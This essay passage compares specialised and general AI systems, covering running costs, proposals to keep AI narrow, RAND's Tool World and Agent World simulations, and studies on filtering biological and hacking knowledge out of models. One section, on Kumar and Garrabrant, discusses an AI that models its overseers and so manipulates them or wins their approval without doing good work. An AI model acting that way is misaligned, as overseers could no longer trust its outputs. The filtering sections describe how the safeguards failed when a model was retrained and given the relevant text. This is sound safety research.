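In medicine, specialisation can greatly reduce costs. In 2025, Google reported that MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter model further trained on medical data, scored 87.7% on a set of medical exam questions. This was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, at about a tenth of the running cost. A hospital with a limited budget might accept the small loss of accuracy, although real cases are much less clear-cut than exam questions.

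### Where specialised systems remain in use

Whether a general model is cheaper than a specialised system depends on how much its owner uses it. Suppose a specialised system costs £1 million to build and 1p per decision to run, while a general model costs £50,000 to adapt and 20p per decision. The general model is cheaper up to 5 million decisions, and the specialised system after that. A hospital that needs one schedule a night would never reach 5 million, but a bank that checks ten million card payments a day would get there in half a day.

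General models may get cheaper, which would raise this threshold, but they would also have to be fast enough for the job. Branwen mentions trading programs that act within microseconds, which leaves no time for a large model to write out its reasoning. Builders can use a large model to train a smaller one that is fast enough, as with Waymo's cars.

Accuracy also keeps specialised systems in use. The best predictions of storms and protein structures come from models built for those purposes, and a chess engine still doesn't need a language model. Specialised weather models are trained on decades of measurements, and text about the weather is a poor substitute for that data.

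General agents can use specialised systems without replacing them. In 2023, a research system called ChemCrow gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools, including programs that plan how to make a molecule. GPT-4 chose which tool to use and what to do with the result. It took over some of the chemist's work but still relied on the specialised programs, so ChemCrow at most partly supports the view that general systems are replacing specialised ones.

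When o3 wrote a slow program to check a fast one, it was also creating its own specialised tool. A general agent could similarly write a scheduling program for a hospital and run it every night without thinking through each rota afresh. Such programs look a lot like Drexler's services, except that one general model develops them.

### Could builders stop at narrow systems?

If people are choosing to replace specialised systems with general ones, they could also choose not to. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* proposes restricting systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, while allowing many that lack at least one of the three. A self-driving car, for example, would be acceptable because it isn't general. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, has also argued for controllable AI tools that could bring large benefits in medicine and other fields.

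These proposals treat generality and autonomy as separate, which improves on the simple choice between tools and agents. But they need a rule for systems like Nvidia's contest models. Extra training made each model better at a narrow job, but it may still be able to do most of what the original general model could. Classing it as a narrow tool because of its job could therefore permit a general model. A ban on all general models would cover it, but would also remove the starting point for many specialised systems.

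Supporters of such proposals also have to show that narrow tools can deliver the benefits people hope to get from general AI. The best-known example is curing cancer, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all named as a possible benefit of their work. In a 2026 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argued that superintelligence isn't the best way to cure cancer. She pointed to specialised models that read mammograms, predict whether a drug will be toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Researchers built each model from carefully selected data about one problem.

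Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested that a "country of geniuses in a data center" could fit a century of biological progress into five to ten years. Javorsky replied that a shortage of intelligence isn't what holds medicine back. There are already more scientists than laboratories can support, and although medical knowledge has grown rapidly, the number of approved treatments hasn't grown similarly. Biology also lacks the basic rules that make physics and mathematics easier for AI.

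But a shortage of laboratories would limit narrow tools as well. A toxicity model helps by letting researchers skip some experiments, and a general system might let them skip more by choosing which experiments are worth running across a whole programme. It could also build the specialised models that Javorsky recommends. Javorsky's case is stronger on priorities, because patients can benefit now from tools that already work, while nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will be safe.

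Javorsky also compared the more than $540 billion of AI investment expected in 2026 with the US National Cancer Institute's annual budget of $7.2 billion. The comparison is limited because AI companies are spending that money on products for every industry, and the Institute isn't the only organisation that pays for cancer research. Reducing AI investment also wouldn't automatically increase the Institute's budget.

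### How much would a tools-only economy give up?

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never fully replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's work at least as well as people can, and their owners can make more copies as needed. Sytsma simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 many times, varying the assumptions each time.

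On average, Agent World's economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. Extreme cases raise both averages considerably. In some simulations, Agent World ended up larger by several orders of magnitude. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points, which, if sustained for 20 years, would make its economy only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations.

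The direction of the result follows largely from the model's design, as Sytsma acknowledges. The human population limits the number of researchers in Tool World, whereas Agent World can manufacture more. The model also assumes that people have solved the safety problems, and it leaves out the costs of the transition. It therefore estimates how strong the financial incentive to build agents would be if agents were safe, but it doesn't assess whether that incentive is worth resisting. The estimate is important for anyone who wants to prohibit agents.

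Sytsma compares a world of narrow tools with a world of general agents, so the two differ in generality as well as autonomy. The results don't show how much growth would come from many narrow agents, such as driverless lorries and automatic laboratories. If narrow agents produced most of the gain, Aguirre's proposal would give up much less growth than the comparison suggests.

### AI without models of people

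Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant suggested a different restriction in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They argued that researchers should look for ways to build powerful AI that doesn't model people, for example to solve engineering problems. A system that can't predict how its overseers think would be less able to manipulate them.

They also thought that models of people could make a system harder to check. Suppose developers train a hospital scheduler to produce plans that managers approve of. If the managers later inspect a plan and like it, their approval is weak evidence that the plan is good, because the scheduler has learned what they like. It would be stronger evidence if the scheduler had learned only about beds, staff numbers and operating times.

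Kumar and Garrabrant recognised some difficulties. Developers may put information about people into a system by accident. A record of rotas, for example, also shows how nurses behave. It is also harder to tell a system what we want if it has no information about us. Even a system with a very limited model of people can influence them, as recommender systems do.

Their restriction wouldn't necessarily keep a system narrow. An AI could design engines, materials and computer chips, and solve problems in new areas of physics, without any idea of what a person believes. It would lack one of the abilities in step 2 of the edge-case argument, so people would have to deal with the strike at the hospital. Language models are a poor starting point for such a system, because they learn from text written almost entirely by people, and much of it is about people.

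### Removing dangerous knowledge

If a general model is too useful to give up, developers could try to remove only its dangerous abilities. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that might teach them about biological threats. One filter rejected any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which excluded about 8% of the main training data. Another used a small model to check whether some of those documents did need to be removed.

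The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did no better than chance on the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The models were still resistant to relearning the removed subjects after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

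But the filtered models still did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore be able to answer more questions than its training data suggests. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard that made it harder for a model to use such passages, but the combination failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

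Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and found that removing individual words or parts of words from the training data worked better than removing whole documents. With the finer filter, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The model trained with the finer filter scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

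The filter became more effective as the models grew, but these models were tiny compared with the leading ones. A much larger model might infer some of the missing medical knowledge from the biology in its training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which training directs the unwanted knowledge into chosen parameters, which developers can then remove. This is meant to work even if developers miss some of the dangerous text when labelling it.

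### Removing a skill

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that a skill can be harder to remove than a body of facts. Maier explains that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its general training increased, although nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. The company removed both before releasing a model that anyone could download, but kept the general coding tasks.

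On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks. The released version still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed less than 10 points of a 57-point improvement.

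Moonshot aimed not to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This is a narrower aim than making the model incapable of hacking. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Filtering all the training data from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did, might have had a larger effect.

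K3 may be an example of a general model with a gap in its abilities. In an evaluation by the US standards agency NIST, it failed all 41 attempts to take full control of a program through a security flaw, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned largely from the answers of Anthropic's Claude, which blocks advanced requests about hacking. A US official had accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models in this way. If that explanation is right, K3 was weak at hacking because it had seen few examples. But K3.1 Pro later did much better on Moonshot's test, even with the security material removed.

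The difference between biology and hacking makes sense if hacking consists mostly of skills that programmers need anyway. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, predict what it will do and find its mistakes already has much of what an attacker needs. A fact about a virus is easier to leave out, because knowing how to program doesn't reveal it. This also somewhat supports the training-pressure reading, since practice at general coding seems to have improved a skill Moonshot was trying to limit. However, coding and hacking are closely related, and K3 was already a general model.

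Even after successful filtering, a general model is still general, but with a gap in its knowledge. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses can still write software, advise on taxes and plan a hospital's rota, and it could learn about other subjects from documents it reads while working. Developers can more reliably keep a scheduler narrow by training it only on rotas and admissions and giving it no other source of information. The hospital would then need people, or a separate general model, to handle the strike.
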